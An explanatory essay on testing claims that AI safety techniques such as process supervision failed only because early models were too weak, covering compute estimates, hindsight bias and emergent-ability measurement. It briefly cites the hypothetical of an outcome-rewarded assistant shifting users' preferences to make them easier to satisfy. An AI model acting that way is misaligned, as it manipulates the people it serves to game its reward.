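# Did a safety technique need more capable models? How to check the claim after the technique works

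## What it means to say that the models were too weak

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, or for finding out when they don't. Researchers have to try them on whatever models exist at the time, and some techniques that failed on early language models have worked on later ones. Supporters of such a technique usually say it failed at first because the early models were not capable enough. This explanation, called a "too-weak claim" here, attributes the failure to the models rather than the technique.

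Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the sweeping claim that many safety methods, "such as Constitutional AI or Debate", "can only work on large models". In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and in debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. The quoted sentence doesn't specify how large a model must be for either method to work.

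Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable ones of the day. The claim that earlier models were too weak was one of four specific reasons it gave for this need. The others were that the worst dangers might only arise near human level, that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and that only large models could supply convincing evidence of danger if the danger is real. If the too-weak claim is false, the case for frontier research is weaker, but the other three reasons still support it. Anthropic also acknowledged that research done for safety's sake might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

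In the same post, Anthropic also counted work on new training methods as safety research even where the methods "will only become useful as AI systems become more capable". This seems a reasonable research policy, but it means a technique can fail for years without anyone having to conclude anything from the failures.

In the forum discussion of Anthropic's post, one critic summarized the argument as saying that safety research needs feedback from experiments, the experiments need models that already have the relevant ability, and abilities only appear at certain scales, so progress on safety has to wait for larger models. The critic doubted the premises and thought the conclusion didn't follow from them anyway. If a slight increase in size can take a model from almost no correct three-digit additions to 80%, and nobody can explain why, the critic thought it prudent to stop scaling and work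 out what researchers could have learned about GPT-4 from GPT-3. The critic also complained that Anthropic's habit of planning for optimistic and pessimistic scenarios at once left enough "wiggle room" to justify scaling against any objection. The claim that models were too weak has the same defect if it doesn't specify a sufficient size, because if the technique fails on the next model, people can say that model was too weak as well.

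Elsewhere in the thread, Anthropic answered a question about sudden jumps by saying that even the abrupt changes it had seen tended to spread over order-of-magnitude changes in computing power, though it would not rule out faster ones. If that is right, a too-weak claim is easier to test, because a tenfold range leaves room for several models between failure and success. Another commenter, writing in 2026, thought the best time for such work had passed, because the newer gains in ability are much harder to describe than learning to multiply.

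A technique may need a large model without needing a frontier one. The forum user aysja, responding to a later account of Anthropic's plans, asked why a company slightly behind the frontier could not develop automated attacks on its own models, or methods for controlling untrusted ones. The question also applies to the 2023 statement. The model size a technique requires stays roughly the same as the frontier advances, so even if earlier models were too weak, that supports frontier research only while the required size is near the frontier.

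### Models, training and scale

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After pretraining, the model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In fine-tuning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language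 model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Prompting a model means putting instructions or worked examples into its input, which doesn't change its parameters. In one kind of prompting, the user asks the model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called a chain of thought. Developers can also train a model to produce a chain of thought unprompted.

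The results of a safety technique depend on more than the model's scale. Two models with the same number of parameters can respond quite differently to the same technique if only one has been trained with human feedback, or if only one is prompted for a chain of thought. The recipe is everything apart from scale that affects the result: the mix of training data, the fine-tuning, the prompts, the way of sampling answers and the experimental protocol.

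Scale itself can mean parameters, training data or training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. A standard estimate ties the three together:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training must then work out how to adjust every parameter, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so another 4N. The total is 6N per token. (The estimate leaves out some costs that grow with the length of the text, and for models that use only a part of their parameters on each token, N has to be the part in use.)

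GPT-3, released in 2020, had roughly 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, had roughly 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³. The newer model is about twenty times smaller but used more than twice the training compute. Developers have a commercial reason to build such models, because a small model is cheaper to run.

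If a technique failed on the first of these and worked on the second, the claim that "it needed a larger model" would be false if size is measured by parameters, but might be true if it is measured by compute. Size might also be irrelevant. The compute formula treats all tokens as equal, so it misses any improvement in the data, and it leaves out later prompting. A small recent model can be far more capable than a large old one for reasons that no measure of scale captures.

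### What else could explain a late success

Suppose a technique failed in 2021 and works in 2025. The models may have crossed a real threshold: a level of scale or capability below which the technique fails and above which it works when the recipe stays the same. Several other explanations would also fit these two results.

- The measure changed, or the measure was always one that makes gradual progress look like a jump. A grader who gives credit only for a perfect answer records nothing for a model that gets nine tenths of the way. Researchers dispute how many "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, come from grading of this sort.
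- The recipe changed. Four years bring better fine-tuning and better prompts, and the old model might have managed perfectly well with the new prompt. Often nobody goes back to try.
- The task or the protocol changed. Strictly speaking the protocol belongs to the recipe, but it deserves separate attention, because here the later experiment may answer a different question. Easier problems, a better-informed judge or a feebler baseline can each turn a failure into a success without any improvement in the technique or the model.
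- The difference is chance. On a test of 100 questions where a model gets about half right, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points, and that of the difference between two such scores is about 7. A gap of ten points in one direction or the other will turn up about one time in six when nothing has changed.
- Someone picked the case because it worked. Imagine twenty useless techniques, each tried on five generations of models, with a 5% chance that a useless technique passes any given test. Each has a 23% chance of passing at least once. Four or five of the twenty will therefore have a success to show, most of them after an earlier failure, and those are the ones that people write about. This is survivorship.

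These explanations can all be true at once, even if there is a real threshold. For example, a larger model and a better prompt may each account for half of an improvement. The threshold can also change with the recipe. If a good prompt lets a model of 10 billion parameters do what used to take 50 billion, both numbers are correct for their own prompts. The claim that a technique "can only work on large models" is therefore incomplete unless it includes both the size and the recipe.

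A late success directly shows that the technique can work under the later conditions. This is some evidence that the earlier models were too weak, since that claim would be false if the technique could never work. But it is also evidence for most of the rival explanations.

### Judging a technique after it has worked

People who assess the claim that the models were too weak usually already know that the technique worked, which makes the claim harder to judge. This problem is called hindsight bias, which the review *Hindsight bias* (2012) describes as an inability to "recapture the feeling of uncertainty that preceded an event".

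The classic evidence comes from 1975 experiments described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Participants read a passage of about 150 words on an event that few of them were likely to know. One passage was about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. All participants gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information.

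Participants who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across events and groups. In every one, people who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This happened even when the reported outcome was false. The feeling that an outcome was inevitable is therefore poor evidence about why it happened.

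Two further findings bear closely on claims that models were too weak. Participants rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their ratings depended on the ending. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed more important to people who believed the British had won. In a separate study that Fischhoff summarises, people forecast the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the USSR. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

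The same thing could happen with a safety technique. Someone who knows that it worked on a later model might look back at the failed experiment, see the small parameter count as decisive, and overlook the clumsy prompt. Supporters might sincerely recall having said all along that it needed better models. If the technique had failed again, the same experiment would probably have looked like an early sign of a bad idea. This is an extrapolation, since no one in these studies was judging AI research. A 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff is closer, because its participants judged the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of it, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

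Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is less settled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failed ones. One of the failures, the preregistered Brazilian study *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference among 431 people between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. An exploratory analysis that pooled all of the study's comparisons found an effect of only 0.12. These results don't justify subtracting a fixed number of points from anyone's confidence.

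Telling people to be careful also does little to help. In Fischhoff's second experiment, participants were told to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average. The retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect, while helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might have some. For a safety technique, that means checking the old prompts, scores and published predictions rather than relying on anyone's memory of them.

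The first step in checking the claim that the models were too weak is to state it precisely and list everything that changed between the failure and the success. The next steps are to examine the measure and then to separate the effect of scale from the effects of prompts and training, where possible by retesting the later recipe on small or old models. The last steps are to look for a dated forecast and to count the techniques that were excused in the same way but never worked.

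## Stating the claim precisely and listing what changed

The claim that a technique "just needed scale" is too vague for an experiment to refute. To make it testable, a supporter has to specify six things. Process supervision is a good example to practise on, because it gave almost no measurable benefit in a 2022 study and a large one in a 2023 study with a much stronger model. The 2022 model may have been too weak, but these results alone don't establish that.

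Process supervision means rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Researchers often use it to train a reward model, a second language model that grades the work of the first, called the solver. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from labels that record whether a solution reached the right final answer, while a process-supervised one learns from labels on the individual steps. After this training, the solver writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one.

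The safety argument for process supervision is that a system rewarded only for results may get them in ways nobody would approve of. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that shifts its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

### What the claim has to name

- The technique, in the version that researchers tried. "Process supervision" covers both choosing among finished solutions and training the solver itself, and a result for one may not carry over to the other.
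- The required ability, which is the specific skill that the technique needs from the model. For process supervision, the reward model has to tell whether a step is correct given the steps before it. Once someone names the ability, others can test it separately. If a small model spots bad steps well and process supervision still doesn't help, weakness wasn't the problem.
- The measure of scale, and which model it applies to. Parameters and training compute can rank the same two models in opposite orders, as they do for GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B. Process supervision also involves a solver, a reward model and sometimes a third model that supplies the labels. Perhaps only one of them has to be large.
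- The measure of success. Correct final answers and correct reasoning are different measures, and the 2022 study gave different verdicts on them.
- The baseline to beat. A process-supervised reward model might beat a random choice among solutions, or majority voting (taking the most common final answer), or an outcome-supervised reward model. Only the last of these shows that labelling the steps was worth the trouble.
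- The recipe, which has to stay fixed while scale varies.

With these filled in, a claim about process supervision might be that, with 10,000 human step labels, only models with more than 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute can learn to tell valid steps of school arithmetic from invalid ones. Above that threshold, a process-supervised reward model would pick more correct final answers than an outcome-supervised one built from the same base model, and below it there would be no difference. Nobody has proposed this claim, and 10²⁴ is an invented number, but a single clear success below the threshold would refute the claim, as would repeated failures well above it.

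### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Even a fully specified statement can express any of four claims, and people often assert a strong one when they only have evidence for a weak one.

The weakest version of the claim is that results improve with scale. To support it, researchers need rising scores across a same-recipe series, meaning models of several sizes that they trained and tested in the same way. Rising scores don't show that the small models were too weak for the technique, because the baseline usually improves as well. If a technique scores 42%, 62% and 82% on three sizes of model and its baseline scores 40%, 60% and 80%, scale helps a lot, but the technique adds the same two points at each size.

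A stronger claim is that there is a threshold, meaning the technique beats its baseline only above some scale. Most people seem to mean this when they call the early models too weak. To support it, researchers need to run both the technique and the baseline on every model in the series and find a gap near zero at the small sizes and a positive gap at the large ones. The tests at the small sizes also have to be big enough to distinguish no benefit from a modest one, and many aren't.

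Claiming that the change is abrupt requires testing closely spaced models around the threshold, because with only two sizes a hundredfold apart, a gradual change looks the same as a sudden one. It also requires checking the scoring, because some measures make gradual progress look like a jump.

The strongest claim is one of necessity, that no recipe could have made the technique work below the threshold. No experiment can fully establish this, because nobody can try every recipe. Failed attempts by people who badly wanted small models to work would make it more credible, and a theoretical argument that small models can't have the required ability would help too. One success on a small model refutes it. Anthropic's statement that Constitutional AI and debate "can only work on large models" reads most naturally as a necessity claim. (The order of strength is only rough: a technique could be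 impossible below some scale and still improve gradually above it.)

A late success is a single result from above the supposed threshold. It gives no information about smaller models under the same recipe, models of intermediate size, or untried recipes, which the threshold, abruptness and necessity claims depend on. The early failure adds a second data point, but the two usually differ in recipe as well as scale, and either a steep or a gentle curve can pass through both.

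### Listing the differences between the 2022 and 2023 studies

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Their solver generated 96 solutions to each question, and a reward model helped choose the final answer. That answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an outcome-supervised reward model and 14.1% with a process-supervised one, a difference of about nine questions on the 1,319-question test. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the result is compatible with no benefit from process supervision and also with a benefit of two or three points. Saying that process supervision failed in 2022 therefore overstates the result.

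About six months later, a team at OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 as the base model and MATH, a much harder set of problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) report that their process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while the outcome-supervised one did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process-supervised model reached 72.9%, the outcome-supervised one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

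To list what changed, one has to go through the methods of both papers, since the abstracts omit most of it.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 billion parameters | GPT-4, before any training on human feedback |
| Maths training before the comparison | About 7,000 worked solutions | About 1.5 billion tokens of maths text |
| Task | GSM8K | MATH |
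| Human step labels | 9,856 on 1,560 solutions | About 800,000 on 75,000 solutions |
| Solutions that people labelled | Answers to problems that the majority vote got wrong | Mostly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly |
| Starting point of the process-supervised model | The finished outcome-supervised model | The base model after its maths training |
| Data for the outcome-supervised model | 96 solutions per problem | 100 solutions per problem |
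| Step score | Probability that all steps so far are correct | Probability that this step is correct, multiplied across steps |
| Choice of answer | Vote among 96 solutions, weighted by score | Highest score among up to 1,860 solutions |
| Result | 14.1% wrong, against 14.8% for outcome supervision | 78.2% right, clearly ahead of outcome supervision |

Lightman and colleagues name three of these differences: a more capable base model, much more human feedback and a harder task. They attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 result to the amount of supervision. In their data, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision lead to similar performance, but process supervision performs better as the number of step labels grows. The 2023 study had about 80 times as many step labels as the 2022 study.

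The starting point of the process-supervised model may also matter, though it isn't among the three. Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started with a copy of the outcome-supervised model and trained it further at a low learning rate. Two reward models that share most of their training will tend to pick the same answers, whatever the size of the base model.

This also makes the data harder to count. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision needed less labelling, because a final answer takes a few tokens to write and a worked solution takes hundreds. Lightman and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that process supervision achieved its results with less data. That is right if one counts solutions, since the outcome-supervised model learned from roughly 680,000 automatically graded ones. But the process-supervised model inherited what the outcome-supervised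 model had learned from them.

The scoring rule looks less important. Lightman and colleagues tried taking the lowest step score instead of the product, and counting ambiguous steps as wrong. All four combinations of these choices scored between 77.4% and 78.2%.

The task is a more serious candidate. In the 2022 study, the outcome-supervised model's judgments agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77%. It had apparently learned to check steps without seeing any step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking steps was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be peculiar to maths problems of this kind, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. If so, step labels could add little. The result also counts against the claim that the model was too weak, because the 70-billion-parameter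 model seems to have had much of the required ability.

MATH left more room for improvement. Lightman and colleagues found that outcome supervision worked noticeably better when the labels accounted for bad reasoning behind a right answer, which suggests that labeling such solutions correct had made the ordinary outcome-supervised model less accurate.

The measure of success matters at least as much. Uesato and colleagues also had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. They found errors in the reasoning for 12.4% of correct answers from a system trained only on final answers, apart from a few worked examples in its prompt, and for 3.5% from a system trained on worked solutions and step labels. These rates are noisy, but by this measure process supervision already worked in 2022, so there was no failure that a lack of scale could explain. This is arguably the better measure for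 safety, where the concern is a result that looks right but has something wrong behind it.

### What the small-scale experiments imply

Lightman and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on models similar in design to GPT-4 but pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A small solver wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. The researchers trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: step labels, a single right-or-wrong label from the same source as the step labels, and a check of the final answer. Training on step labels, known as process supervision, gave the best results at every amount of data. They concluded that large models "are not necessary to observe benefits from process supervision".

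A rough calculation further weakens the scale explanation. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it near 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would give the small 2023 models about 10²³. The 2022 base model appears to be DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 5.9 × 10²³. If these figures are even roughly right, process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision in 2023 on models trained with about a sixth of the compute of the model that had shown no clear benefit in 2022.

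The large process-supervised reward model labelled the small models' solutions, because human labellers would have cost too much. A supporter of the scale explanation could therefore say that process supervision still needed a large model, as the labeller. I don't find this very convincing as an account of 2022, since human labellers were available then too, but labels from a model may be more consistent than human ones and easier for a small model to learn. The experiments also used MATH and extra maths training, so they don't show whether the labels or the task made the difference. Testing both the old and new labels on both the old and new tasks could separate the two effects.

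### Process rewards in small models since 2023

Later work mostly closes the loophole. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters directly on the 800,000 human labels from the 2023 study, then used the models to choose among 16 solutions per problem on MATH and on GSM8K, the task from 2022. Among reward models that output a score directly, process supervision beat outcome supervision. The outcome-supervised version with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than majority voting.

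This refutes any threshold in parameter count between the two original studies, since the smaller model had about one forty-seventh as many parameters as the 2022 model. It doesn't refute a threshold in capability, because the base models had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and may well be better at maths than the 2022 model was.

The smallest recent case is a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained it on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. It answered 63.73% of test questions correctly when rewarded for steps and 53.75% when rewarded for final answers. A program checked each step against a reference solution, so the method did not need a model that could judge steps, as the 2022 and 2023 studies did. The evidence is weak because there was only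 one training run per condition. On a sample of 45 questions, the model rewarded for steps also produced logically valid reasoning less often than the one rewarded for final answers, 22% of the time against 40%. This is the reverse of the 2022 pattern, in which the clearest benefit was in the reasoning.

Other recent studies support the weak claim that scale helps. *DRT* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images and text, varied only the size of the reward model in one experiment. Every size from 14 billion parameters up came within one point of the 235-billion-parameter version, and only the 8-billion-parameter one fell short. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model beat a 7-billion-parameter one, but the smaller one still gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than majority voting. Neither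 comparison appears to show a technique that works only above a certain size.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) come closer to a same-recipe series in *LeanPRM*. They trained verifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters to find the faulty steps in mathematical proofs, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Training improved the verifiers at every size on three of five benchmarks. The baseline was the same model without the training, so the gains show that small models can learn from step labels, but not whether step labels beat outcome labels at 0.6 billion parameters.

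The same study shows how much labels can matter at a fixed model size. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on the 2023 human labels marked every step correctly in 60.3% of the test proofs. A verifier of the same size, trained on the Lean labels for the same number of updates, did so in 74.7%. The test proofs came from the same process as the Lean training data, which favours the second verifier. On another benchmark, ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels did better.

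Sometimes the recipe changes by redefining what the reward measures. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) reports that process-supervised reward models with automatically generated labels had so far beaten outcome-supervised ones by only 1–2%, which could easily have led people to conclude again that the method needed larger models. The paper instead redefines the reward for a step as the change it makes to a solver's chance of eventually reaching the right answer. With that definition, it reports accuracy about 10% higher than outcome supervision when searching for solutions.

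These results make it very hard to defend the claim that process supervision in maths needs larger models, and a threshold claim would need to be about capability rather than parameter count. Outside maths, process supervision still has trouble, and scale doesn't obviously help. Lee and colleagues used base models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and found that, across 14 subjects including law and medicine, reward models trained on step labels did no better than those trained on outcome labels. They blame noisy automatic labels and long solutions, which give a grader more chances to reject a good step. Process-supervised models also did badly on solutions that contain a mistake and then recover from it, and on those the 7-billion-parameter versions did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that the larger models had learned more faithfully from training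 data in which nothing after the first mistake counts as correct.

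## Checking whether the measure created the threshold

How well process supervision seemed to work in 2022 depended on whether researchers counted right answers or sound reasoning. The choice of measure can also create an apparent threshold when a study compares models of different sizes, and a different measure might remove it.

Most research on this effect concerns "emergent" abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. In one of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute (13 billion parameters),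 and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ (68 billion).

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives its best example of a failure caused by weak models in Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the architectural changes they had suggested, and its score jumped between 62 and 540 billion parameters. So people do sometimes blame a model's design when the model only needed to be larger.

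### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose an answer takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and success on one step is independent of success on the others. The first two steps are both right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole answer with probability

p^L

With 30 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right gets about 4% of answers right. At 95% per step it gets 21% of answers right, at 98% it gets 55%, and at 99% it gets 74%. A model that improves from 50% to 80% per step still gets only about one answer in 800 right, up from one in a billion. Anyone who sees only the share of right answers will conclude that the ability appeared somewhere above 90% accuracy per step.

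Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combine this formula with the way models improve as they grow. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so p = exp(−loss). Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models get larger. If it falls as (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants, then

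share of answers right ≈ exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

In this formula, the success rate changes smoothly with model size. On a logarithmic axis of model size, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. If ten times the parameters halve the loss, a 30-step answer needs a model with about 80,000 times the parameters to reach the success rate of a single step. The size at which a technique "starts to work" may therefore depend heavily on how long the test answers are.

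Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. A model that misreads a problem will get many steps wrong together, and when errors cluster like this, it gets more whole answers right than p^L predicts. The formula is still good enough for a rough check on published scores.

Three-digit addition is a good case for this check because the forum critic of Anthropic's strategy mentioned it as an ability that a slight increase in size could unlock. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the usual figures: 1% of sums right with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The largest gain therefore came with a thirteenfold increase in size, not a slight one. If every answer had three digits and the digits were independent, the success rate per digit would be the cube root of each score, or about 22%,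 43% and 93%. The first increase, roughly a doubling, adds just over 20 points and the thirteenfold increase adds about 50, so the gain per doubling gets smaller. The jump disappears when success is measured per digit, although three models are too few to say much about the shape of the curve.

A small test makes the illusion of a threshold worse. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 0.995^100 chance, about 61%, of getting nothing right in 100 trials. A researcher who reports this as 0% has a very imprecise measurement, because the result is also compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The researcher would need about 600 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from this model.

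### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and reported smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance.

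Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They reasoned that if abilities really emerged, the jumps should show up under any sensible measure of a task. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities, annotated by hand by one of Wei's team, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the cases. Exact string match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, while multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

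"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's public outputs with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model assigns to the options.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly. They got similar results by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

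These tests show that a strict measure can produce a jump by itself, but it's less clear that strict measures produced all the published jumps. Berti and colleagues point out that some of the rescored arithmetic curves are irregular, and that a logarithmic axis can make a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. If the right sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, it has made a one-token error but is off by 7,000. Another weakness is the 26-fold gap in size between the two largest GPT-3 models, which could hide either a smooth rise or a sudden jump.

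The BIG-Bench count also depends on a cutoff. The emergence score is the total change in performance divided by the typical change between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer's team required a score above 100. Four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models even while scores stayed near random. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer's team can reply that multiple-choice grading can also turn gradual improvement into a sudden jump. They also say that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that their paper doesn't rule out real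 ones.

Chance could produce a few more apparent thresholds. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families, so there are nearly 90,000 combinations that could show a striking curve.

### Techniques that have to beat a baseline

A model can score zero on an ability, but a safety technique usually "works" if it does better than a baseline. Wei and colleagues extend their definition of emergence to techniques, calling one emergent if it gives no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They report that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, although another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

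A definition like this turns any smooth gain that crosses zero into a change from failure to success. Suppose a technique changes the score by −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 points on models with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters. You could truthfully write that the technique fails up to 10 billion parameters and works above that, although the effect rises by the same 2 points at each step. Asking a model to criticise its own answer might well behave like this, since a weak critic spoils good answers and a better one repairs bad ones.

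The crossing point is a real threshold, because the technique beats its baseline only above it, but it depends on the comparison as much as on the models. Improving the baseline by two points at every size would move the crossing from 10 to 30 billion parameters. The apparent threshold also depends on sample size. On a test of 500 questions with scores near 50%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a researcher who waits for statistical significance needs a gain of about 6. None of the five models would reach that, and people might conclude that even 100 billion parameters were too few.

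Strict scoring distorts gains even more than it distorts scores. The table shows a hypothetical technique for a task that takes 30 steps to answer. The technique adds one percentage point to the success rate on each step, at every level of ability.

| Steps right, baseline | Steps right, with technique | Answers right, baseline | Answers right, with technique | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
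| 80% | 81% | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 91% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 96% | 21.5% | 29.4% | 7.9 |
| 98% | 99% | 54.5% | 74.0% | 19.4 |

No ordinary test would detect the gain in the first row, but almost any would detect the gain in the last. The supporters would say that the technique needed a capable model, and the results would seem to confirm this, even though the technique did the same thing at every level. A point is arguably worth more at 98%, where it removes half of the remaining errors. But if the technique instead removes a tenth of the errors at every level, the gain is about 0.1 points in the first row and between 3 and 4 in the last, so the technique still seems to fail on the weak model.

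### Thresholds that survive a change of measure

The strongest evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same architecture and the same mix of English and Chinese text, so the models form a same-recipe series. For the main experiment, they trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals during training on 12 sets of questions.

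On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Those four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same turning point. The Brier score improved earlier, but, as they point out, a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at identifying the correct option. With four options, a model that is always certain and right a quarter of the time scores 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Before the turning point, the models' scores were no better than 0.75. A continuous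 measure can therefore make progress look gradual when it isn't, just as a strict measure can make it look sudden.

The scores start to rise gradually at this point rather than jumping, and the threshold is a level of loss rather than a number of parameters. In 28 smaller runs, models with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens scored close to chance on the same four tests, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the main experiment was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Concluding from the smaller runs that small models can't do these tests would have confused the effect of short training with the effect of small size. The value 2.2 also doesn't apply to other studies, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. The check with continuous scoring covered only the exams, so the evidence for a threshold in maths comes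 only from strict scoring.

Averages can also hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in six such tasks by difficulty and uses a continuous score. It reports that as models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. When one group improves as another gets worse, the average can stay flat until both improve together.

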